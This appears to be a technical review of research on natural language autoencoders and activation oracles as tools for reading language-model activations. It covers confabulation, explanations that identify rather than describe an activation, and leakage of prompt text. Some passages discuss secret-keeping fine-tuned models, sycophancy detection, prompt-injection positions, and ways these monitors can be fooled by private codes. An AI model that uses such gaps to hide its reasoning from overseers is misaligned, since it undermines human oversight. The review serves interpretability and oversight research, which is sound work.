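R = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂‖² dλ, from λ = −8 to λ = 8

R is a lower bound on the log-probability that the reconstructor assigns to the activation given the explanation, plus a term that is the same for every explanation of that activation. The reward therefore favours explanations that make the actual activation more probable, even if they don't change the average of the possible activations.

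The four directions show why this helps. Suppose the true activation points right, or (1, 0), and the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal. After rescaling, the noisy copy lies at (0.55, 0.5), almost equally close to right and up. Without an explanation, the best probabilities are about 51% for right and 44% for up, with the rest split between left and down. The best estimate is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, so the estimate moves to (0.91, 0) and the error falls below 0.01. Over the whole range of noise levels, the word increases the expected reward by about ln 2 nats, which equals the one bit of information it conveys.

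The text makes little difference when the copy is almost clean, because the activation is already visible. When the copy is almost pure noise, only the average matters, as in ordinary reconstruction. On Qwen, about 96% of the variance used to rank competing explanations came from the noise levels between λ = −4 and λ = 4.

In an earlier version of the reward, a rising reconstruction score hid a problem. The reconstructor generated sixteen possible activations from each explanation, and the reward depended on how close they were to the real one and how widely they were spread. FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50 during training, but the spread became too narrow in most directions, falling from 96% to 78% of the correct variance. The reconstructor was getting better at the average and worse at representing the alternatives. Lek and colleagues discovered this by comparing the spread of the generated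 activations with that of real ones, which the reward did not do, and they abandoned the reward as a result.

The reconstructor also adapted to the verbalizer's current wording. Over the first 200 updates, its score improved by 38.8 units on explanations from the newer verbalizer, but by only 5.7 on explanations from the warm start. This could be a sign of a code that works only between the two models. But at least some of the improvement did not depend on the models adapting to each other, because a fixed reconstructor also scored higher on the newer explanations (0.466) than on the old ones (0.332).

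### What the new reward changed

Lek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on all three models. For each run, they chose the checkpoint between updates 1,300 and 1,600 with the highest average usefulness.

| Target model | Reward | Classification | Continuation | Behaviour | Assertion risk | Writing faults per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reconstruction | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
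| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 96.6 | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Reconstruction | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Reconstruction | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 95.4 | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Assertion risk was 8.5 to 17 points lower with Flow-NLA than with ordinary training, and average usefulness differed by little more than a point in either direction. Over the later part of Flow-NLA training, explanations had only 0.23 to 0.32 more writing faults each than after the warm start, and assertion risk stayed near or below its starting level. On Qwen and Gemma, hard-negative separation was slightly lower than with ordinary training. If Flow-NLA had reduced unsupported claims only by making explanations vague, separation should have fallen much further.

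Even so, 61% to 73% of the claims were still contradicted or unsupported. Flow-NLA mostly kept training from raising this share, but did little to lower it from its level after the warm start.

The new reward can still favour false text because it depends only on how well the text predicts the activation. If a decoder consistently swaps two kings' names, for example, the false name narrows down the possible activations exactly as well as the true one, so it can earn the same reward. A wrong name that resembles the right one, such as "Ellzell" for "Grizzell", can also earn credit without any private convention. Lek and colleagues note that supervision from the source text could reduce unsupported wording, but would pull explanations away from what the activation alone reveals.

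It is therefore unclear why Flow-NLA reduced confabulation. It may be because Flow-NLA rewards partial knowledge. If a verbalizer can recover only that the answer is "horizontal", Flow-NLA gives it some reward for writing that, while ordinary training more strongly encourages it to fill the space with specific guesses. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two methods also differ in other ways. Flow-NLA scores explanations with a slowly changing average of recent reconstructors, while ordinary training uses the current one. If Lek and colleagues kept the logarithm from Anthropic's recipe in their ordinary runs, Flow-NLA's better writing may come partly from omitting it, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw better writing without it. Adding these changes to ordinary training one at a time would show how much the denoising itself contributes.

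### Why studies disagree about confabulation

Researchers have reported four different trends in the truth of explanations during training.

| Study | Target models | Judge | What the measure counts | Length of training | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 in the detailed analysis | Verifiably false claims about the source | Different for each model, to an FVE of 0.6–0.8 | False claims roughly flat |
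| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Truth of each claim from 0 to 1, skipping claims it can't determine | 780 iterations, to an FVE of 0.70 | Plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Contradicted and unsupported claims, skipping predictions | About 1,600 updates, to an FVE of about 0.75 | Assertion risk rose, by at most 11 points |
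| Bazzani and Mossing | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct claims as a share of those graded correct or incorrect | 500 iterations | Accuracy rose over the first 100 iterations |

Some of the disagreement may come from claims that the passage neither confirms nor contradicts, such as the price of a workshop when the advertisement gives none. Lek and colleagues count such claims as unsupported, while the other measures may leave them out. Suppose an explanation has three true claims, four false ones and three that the passage leaves open before training, and three true, three false and six open afterward. The unsupported share rises from 70% to 75% by Lek and colleagues' measure, but accuracy among the claims that the passage confirms or contradicts also rises, from 43% to 50%.

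This could reconcile Lek and colleagues' results with Anthropic's, but it doesn't fit Zhang and Turner's. Their judge also skipped claims whose truth it couldn't determine, and plausibility still fell by almost two thirds. Both teams trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's recipe, but they used different judges, documents and authors for the warm-start descriptions. Since both found that explanations became less truthful, the decline on this model is unlikely to be an artifact of one judge.

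The difference between models may therefore matter more. A more capable verbalizer may more easily write true statements that also help reconstruction, so training would be less likely to replace them. The released NLAs for the two largest open models also have the lowest assertion risks, but those figures describe finished NLAs and don't show whether the rate stayed flat during training. Size can't explain everything, because Qwen3-8B is about as small as the models whose explanations got worse. Bazzani and Mossing's result is an average over four training recipes, three of which gave the verbalizer activations from several layers. The extra information could have made true claims easier to write. An early improvement also doesn't rule out a later decline.

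Longer training doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. Zhang and Turner's run had about half as many iterations as Lek and colleagues' runs, but apparently a larger decline. Final FVE doesn't explain it either, since the Claude NLAs reached a similar range without an increase in false claims.

The length limit on explanations may also contribute. Anthropic's Claude NLAs can write almost 500 tokens, compared with 150 in the open-model experiments. With less space, a decoder is more likely to drop a true sentence in favor of loosely related phrases that help the reconstructor more. This could also explain why the writing got worse, but the Claude explanations became harder to read too, so a tight limit can't be the only cause.

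Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred from the flat rate that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage confabulation directly. That inference is weaker now that two groups have seen confabulation increase in small models. But it may still hold for the Claude NLAs, whose intermediate versions nobody outside Anthropic has tested. Lek and colleagues used one judge for all the open models, but examined only the final versions of Anthropic's released NLAs. Running the same judge on the same passages throughout training, for both large and small models, would show whether the models really differ or were just measured differently.

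## Explanations that identify an activation without describing it

An NLA's explanation may contain enough information to pick out one activation from a large set and still mislead anyone who believes its claims about that activation. Similarly, a library shelf mark lets a reader find one book among a million without learning what the book argues. Šekrst and Geld, and separately Denamganaï, argued in October 2026 that reconstruction training rewards an explanation for picking out the activation but not for describing it. Chalnev had already reported some evidence for this.

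### Finding one activation among a thousand

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer was warm-started on about 50,000 examples of either answering questions about an activation, as in LatentQA, or predicting the tokens around it, then trained with GRPO for 4,000 steps. At each step it wrote four descriptions of an activation, each up to 128 tokens long, and the reward was the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original. A KL penalty kept its output close to that of the unmodified Qwen3-8B.

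Chalnev had the verbalizer describe 1,000 activations and turned each description back into a vector. The original activation was the nearest of the 1,000 to that vector 95.7% of the time, and among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. Chalnev comments that this "mostly confirms that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information, and 128 tokens can hold far more than that. A description can therefore get many details wrong and still succeed, as long as no other activation in the pool fits it better. In one example, the passage is about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description has Sarah giving away marbles. That description succeeds if no other passage in the pool is about a girl giving away things that someone has counted. The test also uses the reconstructor that was trained with the verbalizer, so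 a private code between the two would pass it.

Chalnev next tested whether the descriptions conveyed particular properties of the text. GPT-5 read each description and answered a yes-or-no question, and a linear probe predicted the answer directly from the activation. The table shows the results for activations at the last token.

| Property | Linear probe | GPT-5 reading the description |
|---|---|---|
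| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person in a biography | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The probes did better on every task, but they had an advantage because each was trained for a single question, while a description has to serve every question at once. A description can also leave out someone's gender without being false. The verbalizer scored close to chance on language partly because it was trained only on English. A version also trained on other languages reached 78.5%.

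Chalnev's arithmetic test provides stronger evidence. Chalnev gave the model expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. When the answer had two digits, a probe read the first digit correctly every time. The descriptions never contained the right answer in 50 attempts, and they mostly mentioned numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15 regardless of the expression. So the activation contained information about the answer, but the verbalizer gave a wrong number instead.

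Even a correct number would not have shown that the target model had computed the answer. As Chalnev points out, a verbalizer that can recover the arithmetic problem from the activation could solve it while writing the description.

### Clauses that point and clauses that explain

Šekrst and Geld argue that an explanation can contain both identifying clauses, which pick out a state, and characterizing clauses, which describe what the state does in the computation. In their example, an explanation says that a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the mention of the words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score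 only if the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

An explanation can also be entirely true and still lack a characterizing clause. Suppose that, in the example of Dallas and its state capital, a reconstructor can recover Texas from either of two descriptions of the model's internal state, "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Only the first helps a reader understand how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld admit that the example is idealized, since a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it equally well.

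They compare the problem to choice-blindness experiments by Johansson and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these reasons couldn't be right because they had a record of the original choice. An auditor who reads an NLA's account of why a model acted usually has no such record.

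The argument is sound about what the score can show, but it does not establish how often characterizing clauses are false, or how often they add nothing to the score. Šekrst and Geld ran no experiments. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, but those claims were all about the input text. It is an open empirical question whether a clause such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" usually affects the reconstruction.

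### Training and oversight as different games

Denamganaï instead asks whether an explanation helps a listener tell a true account of an activation from a false account of the same activation. Both accounts can be about the input text, so a false account can fail this test even if it contains only what Šekrst and Geld would call identifying clauses.

He treats NLA training and oversight as two versions of a referential game, a game between a speaker and a listener based on Lewis's signalling games. Training is the generative version, where the listener has to reconstruct what the speaker saw. Oversight is a discriminative version, where the listener has to rank the true account highest among several candidates. The speaker never sees the false candidates, so it can't choose its words to rule them out.

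Denamganaï tested this on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 conversations between users and chatbots. The pair's own reconstructor acted as the listener. It turned each candidate account c into a vector and compared that with the true activation h:

score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

No human monitor sees h, and the reconstructor can use any conventions the pair has developed, so Denamganaï regards this listener as a generous stand-in for a person. For each conversation, he measured the share of false candidates that scored lower than the true account. Guessing would give 50%.

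The true explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations, eight for each of the 40. He then had a language model change one claim in the true explanation while keeping nearly all the wording. For example, an explanation about trademark compliance became one about copyright compliance. Another model checked that each edit had changed the meaning. Against these edited versions, the true explanation won only 60.2% of the time across 35 conversations. The 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

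An edited account also identified its activation among all 40 about as often as the original did (94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0%). This is the paper's best evidence that a text can identify an activation whether or not one of its claims is true.

On average, changing one claim in an explanation moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the activation, while using another conversation's explanation moved it 23.86 degrees further. A light paraphrase that kept every claim moved it 1.78 degrees further. Paraphrases change more words than the one-claim edits, so the comparison isn't exact, but a false claim barely increased the error when the rest of the wording stayed the same.

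The fluent rivals were easier to reject than random word swaps of the same size, contrary to what Denamganaï had expected. Six ways of swapping a single word gave results between 48% and 51%, compared with 60.2% for the edits that changed a claim. The reconstructor may therefore respond weakly to a claim's meaning, although the difference is barely significant.

### How much the 60% figure can bear

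The experiment depends on the verbalizer's own explanation being true, as Denamganaï acknowledges. He checked that the new content in each rival was absent from the conversation, but nobody checked that the original claim was correct. Most claims by Anthropic's NLA for this model failed Lek and colleagues' check against the source text. If an edit replaces one false claim with another, there is no reason to expect either version to win.

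This could hide a much stronger response to truth. Suppose only a third of the edited claims were originally true and the reconstructor was at chance on the rest. To get 60.2% overall, it would have to favor the true version about 81% of the time on that third. The retrieval result doesn't have this problem, because it shows that changing the claim made almost no difference, whichever version was true.

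In a separate test on 60 conversations, Denamganaï checked whether the reconstructor works poorly on text by an outside author. An outside model reworded the explanations but kept their meaning. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to the one produced from another conversation's explanation. Unfamiliar wording is therefore unlikely to explain the 60.2%. The test does not rule out a private code like the swapped names, because a paraphrase would preserve it.

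He offers a conjecture about why identification can succeed where discrimination fails. Let w be the share of the wording that an edit changes. Suppose the reconstruction moves by at most an angle L·w, and the resulting difference between the two scores is noisy, with a normal distribution of spread σ. The average difference is then at most C·L·w for some constant C, and the chance that the true account wins is at most

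½ + C·L·w / (σ√(2π))

The rivals changed only about 2% to 4% of the wording, so the bound can be close to one half. This version of the conjecture follows quickly from its assumptions, but Denamganaï has not proved the general one. The bound limits the response to any short edit, whether or not the edit is true, so it explains why one false word is hard to detect but does not show that reconstruction ignores truth as such. Rivals with two or four false claims did no better or worse, but they too changed only one or two words.

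The invented example of the swapped kings illustrates this more directly, because the pair's own reconstructor would score an account with the wrong king above one with the right king.

### Scoring a claim against its negation

A person using an NLA usually wants to know whether a particular claim is true. A listener that scores each claim on its own would need a threshold for accepting it, and there is no obvious way to choose one. Denamganaï suggests scoring both the claim and its negation. Exactly one of them is true, so the listener can accept whichever scores higher.

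For example, the listener could compare "the user is asking about trademarks" with "the user is not asking about trademarks". The negation serves as a reference point, so no threshold is needed. Denamganaï notes that StateWitness, a system that reads hidden states to look for deception, already does something similar by comparing the scores of two forced answers.

His own experiments did not use negations. Trademark and copyright are contraries, meaning they can't both be the subject but can both be wrong, so he had to assume that the original account was true. A real negation would make that assumption unnecessary, although a researcher would still need to know which of the two statements was correct to grade the listener.

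The reconstructor would probably be a poor listener for this test. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim is by −ln μ, where μ is the share of activations it is true of. If one conversation in a thousand is about trademarks, the claim carries 6.9 nats and its negation carries 0.001 nats. The negation is true of almost every activation, so the best single vector for it is close to the average activation. Comparing the claim with that vector effectively uses the average activation's score as a threshold, which the method was meant to avoid. The reconstructor might also treat "not asking about trademarks" as being about trademarks, since it was trained on explanations that mostly describe what is present. A language model that reads the explanation and judges both statements would avoid the first problem and probably the second.

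### What steering adds

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation could change a rhyme, which seems to count against the idea that explanations only identify activations. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides an independent test with a better control. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and applied it to paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning about maths problems. Each explanation ends by predicting the text that comes next. He made two versions of the explanation, replacing this prediction in one with the model continuing its solution and in the other with the model beginning to doubt it. He then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the activation once, at low strength, and counted how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

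| Change at the paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a paragraph starting with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit that predicts continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

In the setting where the target model's behavior had room to change, both edits had the effect their wording suggests, and the random vectors did not. The reconstructor evidently maps the words "Wait, let me double-check that" to a direction that makes the target model express doubt about its work.

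Šekrst and Geld reply that an edited word selects a different region of activation space, and that a word that selected the same region but described it wrongly would have scored just as well. They are right about the score, but their reply doesn't explain why the English meaning of the edit predicts the model's behaviour. At least for words such as "mouse" and "doubt", the target model seems to use the region a word selects for roughly that word's meaning.

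Steering is also limited as evidence about explanations, because it tests how the reconstructor turns words into a vector, while whether an explanation describes an activation depends on how the verbalizer turns the vector into words. At the ordinary breaks, the edit inserted a prediction of doubt that was usually false of the activation, and the model still expressed doubt more often. An edit can therefore work even when the edited text does not describe the activation. Vitenko acknowledges that he did not test whether the verbalizer was needed, since giving the reconstructor two handwritten texts about checking and continuing might have produced a similar direction.

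His longer experiments also gave mixed results. Averaging the "continue" edit over 35 places in one solution produced a fixed direction that shortened the model's answers to grade-school maths problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. Averaging the "doubt" edit over the same places did not reliably add doubt at any of three strengths. Vitenko suggests that the activations there already contained most of what the edit was meant to add, because the model was about to express doubt anyway. The directions also depended on exact wording, as five paraphrases of the "continue" text gave directions with an average cosine of only 0.754, or an angle of about 41 degrees.

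The explanations before any editing are better evidence of description. Vitenko compared paragraph breaks at a similar depth in 289 correct solutions. The word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of explanations when the next paragraph began with it, and in 1.7% when the next paragraph expressed no doubt. The explanations that contained "Wait" before such a paragraph correctly anticipated text the model had not yet written. One of them also correctly indicated that the model had just found a contradiction, but supported this with a quotation that was not in the text.

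### Readers who never see the activation

An explanation that only identified its activation to a trained partner would be little use to anyone else. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question they tried, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the document itself.

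This reader had not trained with the verbalizer and had no access to the activations, so it had to take the words in their ordinary sense. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations only identify the activation. But as Chalnev warns, the verbalizer may have inferred some of the answers from the document's topic and style instead of finding them in the activation.

Another of their tests comes closer to what Šekrst and Geld ask for, because it is about the cause of an answer. Qwen3-8B received 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and checked whether the answer changed, to establish whether the square had caused the error. A judge then had to determine this from the NLA's explanation alone. The judge's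 performance stopped improving after the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions.

### Where the two come apart

Identifying an activation can require partly describing it, depending on which other activations it must be distinguished from. In a pool of unrelated conversations, the topic is usually enough. If two activations in the pool differ only in whether the user asked about trademarks or copyright, the explanation has to convey that difference. The words that convey it still need not be true when read as ordinary English, but released NLAs learned from English descriptions, and most of the evidence suggests that broad terms keep their ordinary meaning.

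An explanation that identifies an activation will usually also get the subject of the passage right, but it will often get names and numbers wrong, as the marbles and arithmetic examples show. Nobody yet knows whether it will be right about a model's purpose, because the experiments have hardly tested such claims.

To show that the gap matters for oversight, critics would need examples from a working NLA where a claim about what a state does fails an intervention test, and replacing it with a correct claim doesn't raise the score. Denamganaï's experiment would also be more convincing if it used claims already confirmed to be true and a reader other than the reconstructor.

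Defenders would need to show that an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention better than either a handwritten text on the same subject or an explanation borrowed from a similar activation. Šekrst and Geld propose a procedure that could be adapted for this. A researcher edits a characterizing clause in the explanation, checks whether the reconstruction changes, and steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions to see whether the model behaves as the clause implies. For the claim about softening bad news, the researcher could write down in advance how the model's tone should change, and how it should change if the state were about social class instead.

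Denamganaï suggests another way to get a known answer, which is to leave a conversation unchanged and steer the target model towards one of two personas, such as honest or deceptive. The transcript would be identical in both cases, so anyone reading just the transcript would have to guess which persona was active. If a reader given the NLA's explanations could reliably tell, the explanations would be describing something about the model's internal state.

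## Readouts that may only restate the prompt

A description of an activation can be accurate and score well while giving an auditor only information that was already in the transcript. NLA training allows this because the text up to a given token fully determines the activation there. If an explanation were long enough to include all of that text, a reconstructor could run the target model's early layers on the text and recover the activation exactly, for an FVE of 1.

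That explanation would be true, but a reader would mistake its perfect score for evidence of insight into the model, when the verbalizer had only restated the model's input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information about a model "privileged" if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting it. In practice, they test for the slightly weaker condition that a verbalizer couldn't have worked out the information from the input text and its own general knowledge.

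### Benchmarks that need no activations

Li and colleagues tested two methods older than NLAs. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into an untrained copy of the model and has the copy complete a prompt about that activation. LIT, the method behind LatentQA, trains a verbalizer to read the activations of every token at one layer. Earlier work had evaluated both on a benchmark where the input names a subject and the verbalizer must supply a related fact, such as the currency of the United States. Li and colleagues added a prompt-only baseline, in which the same language model gets the input text and the question but no activations.

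On Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64% over six kinds of fact. Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and got credit if any of them contained the answer. On Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT beat the baseline on a few kinds of fact, such as an athlete's sport (84% against 76% on Llama), but the grading counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer, which favours a verbalizer trained to answer briefly.

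LIT never saw the input text, so it must have got the subject from the activations, and the results show that the subject was enough. Li and colleagues confirmed this by training another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations at layer 15. Ordinary Llama, answering the questions from the reconstructed text alone, also averaged 64%. When the text was reconstructed from a single activation, which is all an NLA receives, Llama averaged only about 25% or 30%, depending on which model did the reconstruction.

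### The verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer that recovers "United States" can supply "dollar" from what it learned in its own training. To separate the verbalizer's knowledge from the target model's, Li and colleagues invented people who could not have appeared in any existing model's training data. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies and interviews that gave each person six attributes, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They then gave verbalizers the target model's activations from prompts that named a person, and asked about that person's attributes.

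In one version of the data, the attributes fit stereotypes about the person's name. Another version shuffled the attributes among the people, and a third used made-up names and attributes. The table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

| What the target model had learned | What the verbalizer had learned | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical attributes | Nothing about these people | 23% | 33% |
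| Shuffled attributes | Nothing about these people | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up attributes | Nothing about these people | 0% | 0% |
| Made-up attributes | The same made-up world | 35% | 24% |
| Nothing about these people | The made-up world | 37% | 27% |

LIT's accuracy fell from 33% to 4% when the attributes no longer matched the names. When the verbalizers read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled attributes, their answers agreed better with the original stereotypes than with what the model had learned. They were evidently recovering the name and guessing the attributes from it.

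The last two rows show the leak most directly. A verbalizer trained on the made-up world did about as well when the target model had not been trained on it as when it had. The comparison is rough because those two rows used at most ten possible values per attribute, so some answers were right by chance, and Patchscopes had many attempts at each. But LIT had only one attempt, and an activation from a model that was never trained on facts about these people can't have contained their favourite foods.

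All of these models had about eight billion parameters, and Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. Activation oracles have done better on a similar task. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that they recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that did not appear in the input. So not every verbalizer fails this way, but a correct answer still needs a control for what the verbalizer already knew.

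### Text inversion

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli et al., 2026) calls recovering nearby text from an activation "text inversion". Activation oracles are especially likely to do this because about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples are tasks of predicting the words before or after a position. Suppose a model mentions modular arithmetic and then stops to reconsider. An oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may be right, but it may only be repeating a phrase from the previous line.

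To test for this, Jakkli and colleagues kept the words at the position the oracle read the same and changed the context. They gave a model puzzles that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. They then took 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its reasoning about the complete puzzles and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer in both contexts about whether information was missing. It never identified what was missing. However, nobody used a probe to check whether the activations at these phrases encoded that something was missing, so that information may not have been there for the oracle to read.

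A test of sycophancy did include a probe. Qwen3-32B changed its answer to suit the user's opinion without mentioning the user in its reasoning. The researchers scored detection by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, where random guessing scores 0.5. The oracle reached 0.60 when it read the whole response, and the probe reached 0.77. The probe's score is probably too high because the researchers measured it on the probe's training data.

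In another experiment, the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered for a different reason. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, each time restating a keyword from just before the probed tokens. The researchers also ran the oracle without activations on topics that Chinese models censor, and its answers were at least as good as with activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this no-activation run as a standard check.

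The oracles do use their activations for some things. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a language model reading the output could.

The objection also applies to NLAs. They aren't trained to name neighbouring words, but many of their explanations quote the surrounding text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's released verbalizers on prompts that contained a malicious instruction. Explanations were 13 to 66 times more likely to describe the attack at positions inside that instruction than outside it. This could help an auditor find the attack in a long transcript, but a verbalizer that only restated nearby text would produce the same pattern.

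### Swapping the internal state

Concept Lens, a method that outputs phrases instead of explanations, has a similar problem. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) uses it to find intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. In one example, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated intermediate step is "black hole". Concept Lens has the model propose candidate phrases, turns each into a vector, and ranks the candidates by how well they match the activation. The model has the prompt in its context when it proposes candidates, so it could suggest "black hole" from the prompt alone.

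The researchers therefore kept the candidates and their vectors fixed and replaced the activation with one from a paired prompt that required a different concept. The ranking shifted towards the other concept, so it depends on the activation and not just on which phrases the model proposed. The same control would work for an NLA if a judge chose from a fixed list of statements after reading explanations of two different activations.

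But the two activations come from different prompts, so a method that only recovered the prompt would pass. The paper's examples of hidden differences have the same problem. "Humour or irony" ranked 3rd for a phrase in a sarcastic context and 4,930th for the same phrase in a sincere one, but a reader could tell the two apart from the context alone.

An intervention gives better evidence that the concepts are part of the model's computation. Gong and colleagues removed one concept's direction from the activation and added its partner's. The partner's answer replaced the original answer in the model's top ten in 16% to 59% of trials, depending on the model and the version of the method. Adding a random direction had this effect in under 2% of trials.

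### A secret word that isn't in the text

Ruling out text inversion requires activations that differ while the text stays the same. Torrielli and colleagues produced these by fine-tuning copies of four open models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Each copy had one of three words, "moon", "ship" or "snow", which made twelve models in total. They then applied each original model's verbalizer to its fine-tuned copies without retraining the verbalizer.

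The explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Some of those positions were in the models' replies, where the hints might have revealed the word, so the researchers looked separately at the prompts, which asked for the secret but contained none of the three words. The prompt and its formatting were identical for the three copies of each original model. At prompt positions, explanations named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

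Text inversion would have given the same answers for all three copies. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain the difference either, because the same verbalizer read all three. This is good evidence that an NLA can convey privileged information, at least when fine-tuning has added that information to the model.

The task was probably easier than recovering a fictional person's favourite drink. Every verbalizer has already learned the word "moon", and a model trained to hint at it in every conversation is likely to represent it at many positions. A fact about one person may be absent from the activation unless the prompt requires it.

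Leaving the verbalizer unchanged may also have helped. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that were trained on activations from secret-keeping models and developed a blind spot for the hidden concept. Retraining a verbalizer on a suspect model could therefore make the verbalizer worse at finding what the model conceals.

### Predicting what an edit will do

CHIVE, which tests whether interpretability tools help explain ordinary behaviour, gave a much less favourable result. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) built it to find unexpected responses and work out their causes by editing the prompt. Three of the four had also worked on Anthropic's NLAs.

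In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the maximum. When an investigating agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

Each experiment of this kind becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the transcript and estimates the probability that each claim is true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to an interpretability tool. A call to the NLA returns explanations for up to 32 positions.

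Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. None of the tools helped in any setting they tried, with AUROC changing by between −0.012 and +0.004 and every 95% interval including zero. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini-3.1-Pro made the predictions. On short transcripts, giving Opus the NLA's explanation of every token didn't help either.

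The tools' output sometimes corrected Opus's prediction, for example by revealing an association the model had memorised, but it misled Opus about as often. The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For claims whose edit did change the behaviour, a judge found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

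This also helps explain why NLAs did better in Anthropic's audit of a deliberately misaligned model. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave ideas in the activations that are not in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, so an explanation that mentions the parameter names gives Opus nothing new unless it also conveys that they caused the error.

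The test therefore favours reading the transcript. It can only include causes that a change to the prompt can reveal, and it excludes steering and other interventions because they would come close to running the experiment itself. It provides less evidence about states such as an unspoken suspicion of being tested, because there may be no clean way to reveal them by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues still regard the result as a bad sign for those cases, since the tools failed where their output could be checked.

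They also questioned whether Anthropic's own case studies had needed an NLA. They described four of the behaviours to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses. The behaviours included replying in Russian to English prompts and ignoring a calculator result. For every behaviour, both models named the reported cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

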